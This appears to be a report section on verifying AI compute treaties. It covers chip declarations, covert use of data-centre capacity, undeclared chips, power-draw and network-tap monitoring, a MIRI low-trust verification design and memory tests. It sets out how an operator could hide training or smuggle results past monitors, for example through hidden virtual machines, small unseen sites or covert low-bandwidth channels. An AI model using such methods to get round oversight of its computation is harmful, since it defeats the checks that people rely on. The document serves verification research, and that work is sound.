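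Gloria Z describes a system in which companies declare what their chips do, much as countries declare nuclear materials. A company might declare that a certain server used a certain model to turn one text into another, giving hashes in place of the texts. The verifier has to check that the declarations are accurate and complete, and that the declared work follows the agreed policy. Proofs, enclaves and recomputation help to check accuracy, and reviewing the software helps to check compliance with the policy. None of these methods reveals work that the company left out of its declarations.

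### One per cent of a data centre

A provider could run its declared model in an attested virtual machine and start a second, unmonitored virtual machine on the same server. The hardware isolates the two machines, so the first cannot detect the second, and the first machine's attestation report is the same whether or not the second is running.

Gloria Z gives a rough calculation of how much this could matter. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the operator secretly uses 1 per cent of the total:

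10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

A treaty proposed by MIRI would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An operator with enough chips could break the treaty in under four months while accurately declaring 99 per cent of its work. Real training rarely uses chips at full speed, so the run would probably take longer.

The answer depends heavily on where a treaty sets its limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a training limit, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 10²⁷, the same hidden 1 per cent would need more than 300 years to reach the limit. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing a given ability requires, by a factor of about three a year according to *Beyond Training*, so a limit has to fall over time to keep covering the same abilities.

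### Chips that nobody has declared

The hidden chips could also be somewhere else. One remedy is a register that tracks each AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work for new chips, because very few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. The verifier would have to trust the manufacturers' records or send inspectors to count chips in the factories and data centres.

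A register would not find chips that companies have already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect many of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment, but small ones look like other buildings. The table also shows how long a facility of each size would take to reach 10²⁴ operations at the speed used in Gloria Z's calculation.

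| Chips | Power | Visible cooling | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled units | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 116 days |

In one small test, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every facility above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Electricity records have a similar limit, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 AI chips. Using these records also requires the power company's cooperation.

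These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public research suggests. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a country could put a cluster on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal it. Whistleblowers could report a site that satellites miss, but a small site has few employees who might come forward.

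### What a power meter can show

The verifier could measure the electricity used by chips in a known data centre, since every operation consumes some. The verifier can own the meter and place it outside the chips, so the operator's software cannot falsify the reading.

The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies. It depends on the number format, the voltage and even the numbers involved, all of which the operator controls. Suppose a company declares 100 units of work, and honest work costs between 1 and 1.5 joules a unit. The verifier must accept any total up to 150 joules. If the company does the declared work for 1 joule a unit, it has 50 joules to spare, and if hidden work costs only half a joule a unit, it can hide another 100 units. In general, the energy limit is

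hidden work ≤ (highest honest cost − lowest honest cost) × declared work ÷ lowest cost of hidden work

plus some slack for fans and idle equipment. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested whether power readings can rule out hidden work on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings could not exclude hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Perhaps no real schedule can reach this upper limit, but one schedule they tested hid 41 per cent.

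The limit fell to 5.9 per cent under the tightest restrictions Kimpson and colleagues considered, which included rerunning the declared work under the same conditions. That is still far too loose for the treaty example, because 5.9 per cent of 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days. They also assume that the declared work ran, which the verifier would have to confirm in another way.

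The pattern of electricity use is more informative than the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current while the chip answered requests and sat idle. A program that had learned from recordings of this permitted work raised an alarm at anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds. Detectors in two earlier studies, which had learned from labelled examples of training, were 97 to 98 per cent accurate overall, but one caught only 43 per cent of training disguised in a way it had not seen before.

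Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre had that rate, the verifier would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier must also be sure that the initial recordings, which set the alarm level, contain no training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of initial recordings, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

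The experiment used a small model and did not include an operator who adjusts the disguise to fool the monitor. It also tested only for hidden training. A second model answering requests would probably be harder to distinguish from the declared one.

Chips also report their own activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine standard readings, such as temperature and memory use, taken once a second without measurably slowing the chip. However, the readings come from hardware and software that the operator controls.

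### Recording what enters and leaves

A hidden model is of little use if its outputs cannot leave the building. A verifier could therefore install network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, and later ask the operator to explain that traffic.

Taps close to the chips reveal the most but must handle enormous volumes of data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calculates that one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the tap would have to record random samples or process the data immediately.

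*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping the connection between the data centre and the outside world, which carries much less traffic than the network inside. The device hashes everything that crosses the connection and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the data and must produce any part the verifier later asks for.

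An operator might try to smuggle results out in details that nobody would check, such as the exact timing of messages or arbitrary numbers in their headers. The device therefore changes the timing and replaces those numbers with random ones that both sides help generate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The tap is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of a hidden computation out unnoticed, so the verifier has to make sure that no other cable, radio link or person carrying a disk bypasses it. The tap does not stop the computation from running, and it does nothing about undeclared data centres.

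### MIRI's low-trust design

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, builds on this device to describe a whole system for a treaty between rival countries. It assumes that the country that owns the data centre may be working with all of its companies to hide computing, and that the country checking it may be trying to steal model weights and customers' data.

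Cankaya does not look for a chip that both countries could trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip without adding parts or changing its layout, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the sabotage. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

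Each country relies on its own chips and checks what the other's chips send. Both countries need to trust only physical parts that contain no computer logic, such as fibre splitters. In the simplest kind, the glass cores of two fibres are fused together, so the light from one continues into both. Either country can inspect the splitter under a microscope.

The system works in five steps:

1. Taps hash the traffic and send the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives the operator the same signal, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the taps sent nothing else.
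2. The operator keeps the traffic, or a way of reproducing it exactly, along with a list of what each part contained.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
4. At least three computers from different supply chains check the data against the hashes and redo the computation. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third.
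5. The computers release a result only if they agree. If they find no violation, the result may consist only of the hashes they checked.

Steps 1 and 2 capture the evidence, and the remaining steps evaluate it. Cankaya separates capture from evaluation because the taps handle all of the operator's secrets and should be too simple to attack. The taps cannot be reprogrammed, and they hash the traffic without interpreting it. Evaluation, such as deciding whether someone used a model for fraud, takes complicated software that is easier to attack, so that software runs only in the sealed computers and only on a small sample.

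The separation also lets the two countries change the rules without replacing the taps. It lets them re-examine old records with better software, so an operator who cheats today could still be caught later.

The fast AI chips that redo the computation do not need to be trustworthy either. A small, simple computer sends them the input but not the operator's claimed answer, so a compromised chip cannot just repeat that answer.

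Random checks are enough if the operator wants to keep its cheating secret, because a single failed check could expose it. A few thousand checks can limit false records to a small share, however large the data centre is. But the checks cover only records that exist, and a training run can go on for months inside the data centre without sending anything past an outer tap. Cankaya would therefore also compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. If they could have produced a million tokens in an hour and the operator declared 900,000, a tenth of their capacity would be unexplained. To make this comparison, the verifier would need a good estimate of how fast honest software runs.

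Cankaya considers it realistic to limit secret radio, sound or power-line signals to less than a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, sending out the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take about 500 years. But the same channel could carry about 125 characters of text a second, which would be plenty for transmitting a hidden model's advice on designing a weapon.

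The two countries would also have to agree on what to do when a check fails, since the cause could be cheating, a software bug or a faulty chip. Cankaya does not resolve this. Agreeing on it may be the hardest part politically, because a country that cheated could blame a malfunction, and a real malfunction could end the treaty.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has built the system, so these figures are goals. A device that removes hidden signals from network traffic exists as a reprogrammed network switch, but not in the simpler, fixed form that Cankaya thinks a treaty would need. Engineers are still testing whether splitters work at the speeds of a data centre's internal network.

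### Testing what is in memory

A model has to be in a chip's memory to run, so a verifier could also test what the memory contains. In one version, the verifier asks for a calculation that uses randomly chosen parts of the declared weights and sets a short deadline. An operator that had replaced the declared model would have to fetch those parts from elsewhere, which takes longer. Fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, compared with about 0.1 microseconds for reading a server's own memory.

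In another version, the verifier fills all of the memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and then asks for pieces of that data. If the operator keeps even 1 per cent of the memory for something else, a few hundred random requests will probably hit a missing piece. Filling the memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours, so the verifier could not do this constantly, and the operator could load a hidden model as soon as the test ended.

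For a memory test, the verifier has to know how much memory the machines really have and control the clock, probably with a device close to each server. Cankaya treats memory tests as an optional addition to the taps and knows of no demonstration that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's over a network.

### How ready the methods are

*Beyond Training*, a taxonomy published in September 2026, rates 20 ways of governing AI models while they are in use. It relies on published research and on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and looks more briefly at Amazon. When the evidence was unclear, its author, Samar Ansari, chose the more cautious rating. A second person independently rated seven of the methods, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating signed tool calls and readable reasoning one step more cautiously.

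Seven of the 20 are methods of verification:

| Method | Readiness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation from an enclave | Two to three years | The four companies' AI services did not offer it |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Five to ten years | Proofs took too much computing |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Five to ten years | No company offered one |
| Signed tool calls and agent records | Deployable | Outsiders cannot verify where they came from |
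| Reports of capability tests | Deployable | Readers must trust whoever reports the result |
| Records of the sources a model used | Deployable | Someone could alter them undetected |
| Readable reasoning | Deployable | It may not reflect how the model reached its answer |

"Deployable" means only that a major company already sells the underlying technology, so the term is little indication of how well a method resists cheating. The rating for zero-knowledge proofs may already be too pessimistic, since Anthropic and its collaborators released the FlashProve prototype two months later.

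Ansari also rated each of the 20 methods against different kinds of cheater. Seventeen were inadequate against a government that runs its own AI service, and the other three (enclave attestation, signed tool calls and per-customer usage limits) offered only partial protection. Most of the methods depend on the cooperation of a commercial platform, which a government with its own chips does not need.

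### Whether commercial enclaves can grow into a verification system

Some researchers hope to extend technology that companies already buy. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes linking attestation from all the chips in a data centre with tamper-evident cameras and records of who enters. Customers would gain confidence in the service, regulators could check it, and countries might later use the same system to verify a treaty. Aarne says the system would first need more research and precise standards.

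Gloria Z similarly argues that auditors could use the attestation that companies are already building into private inference. If every chip in a data centre had to attest that it was running approved software, the verifier might also get a complete account of that data centre, though current reports cover only individual virtual machines. Gloria Z considers most of the security flaws in enclaves fixable.

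Cankaya objects that an enclave depends on a single chain of trust. Chip makers are unlikely to withstand attacks by foreign governments, let alone pressure from their own. Gloria Z largely accepts this and thinks a treaty that relied only on chip makers from one country would probably be unacceptable. Companies also gain little from defending their products against governments, so the market may never pay for the level of security a treaty needs.

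An American regulator supervising an American company could reasonably start with enclaves, provided that someone independent guards the servers. For a treaty with China, Cankaya's approach of putting taps in data centres is more convincing. But companies have a commercial reason to develop enclaves, because hospitals and banks will pay for private inference, and no commercial reason to let a rival government install taps. Governments that want such a system ready before they negotiate a treaty will probably have to pay for it themselves.
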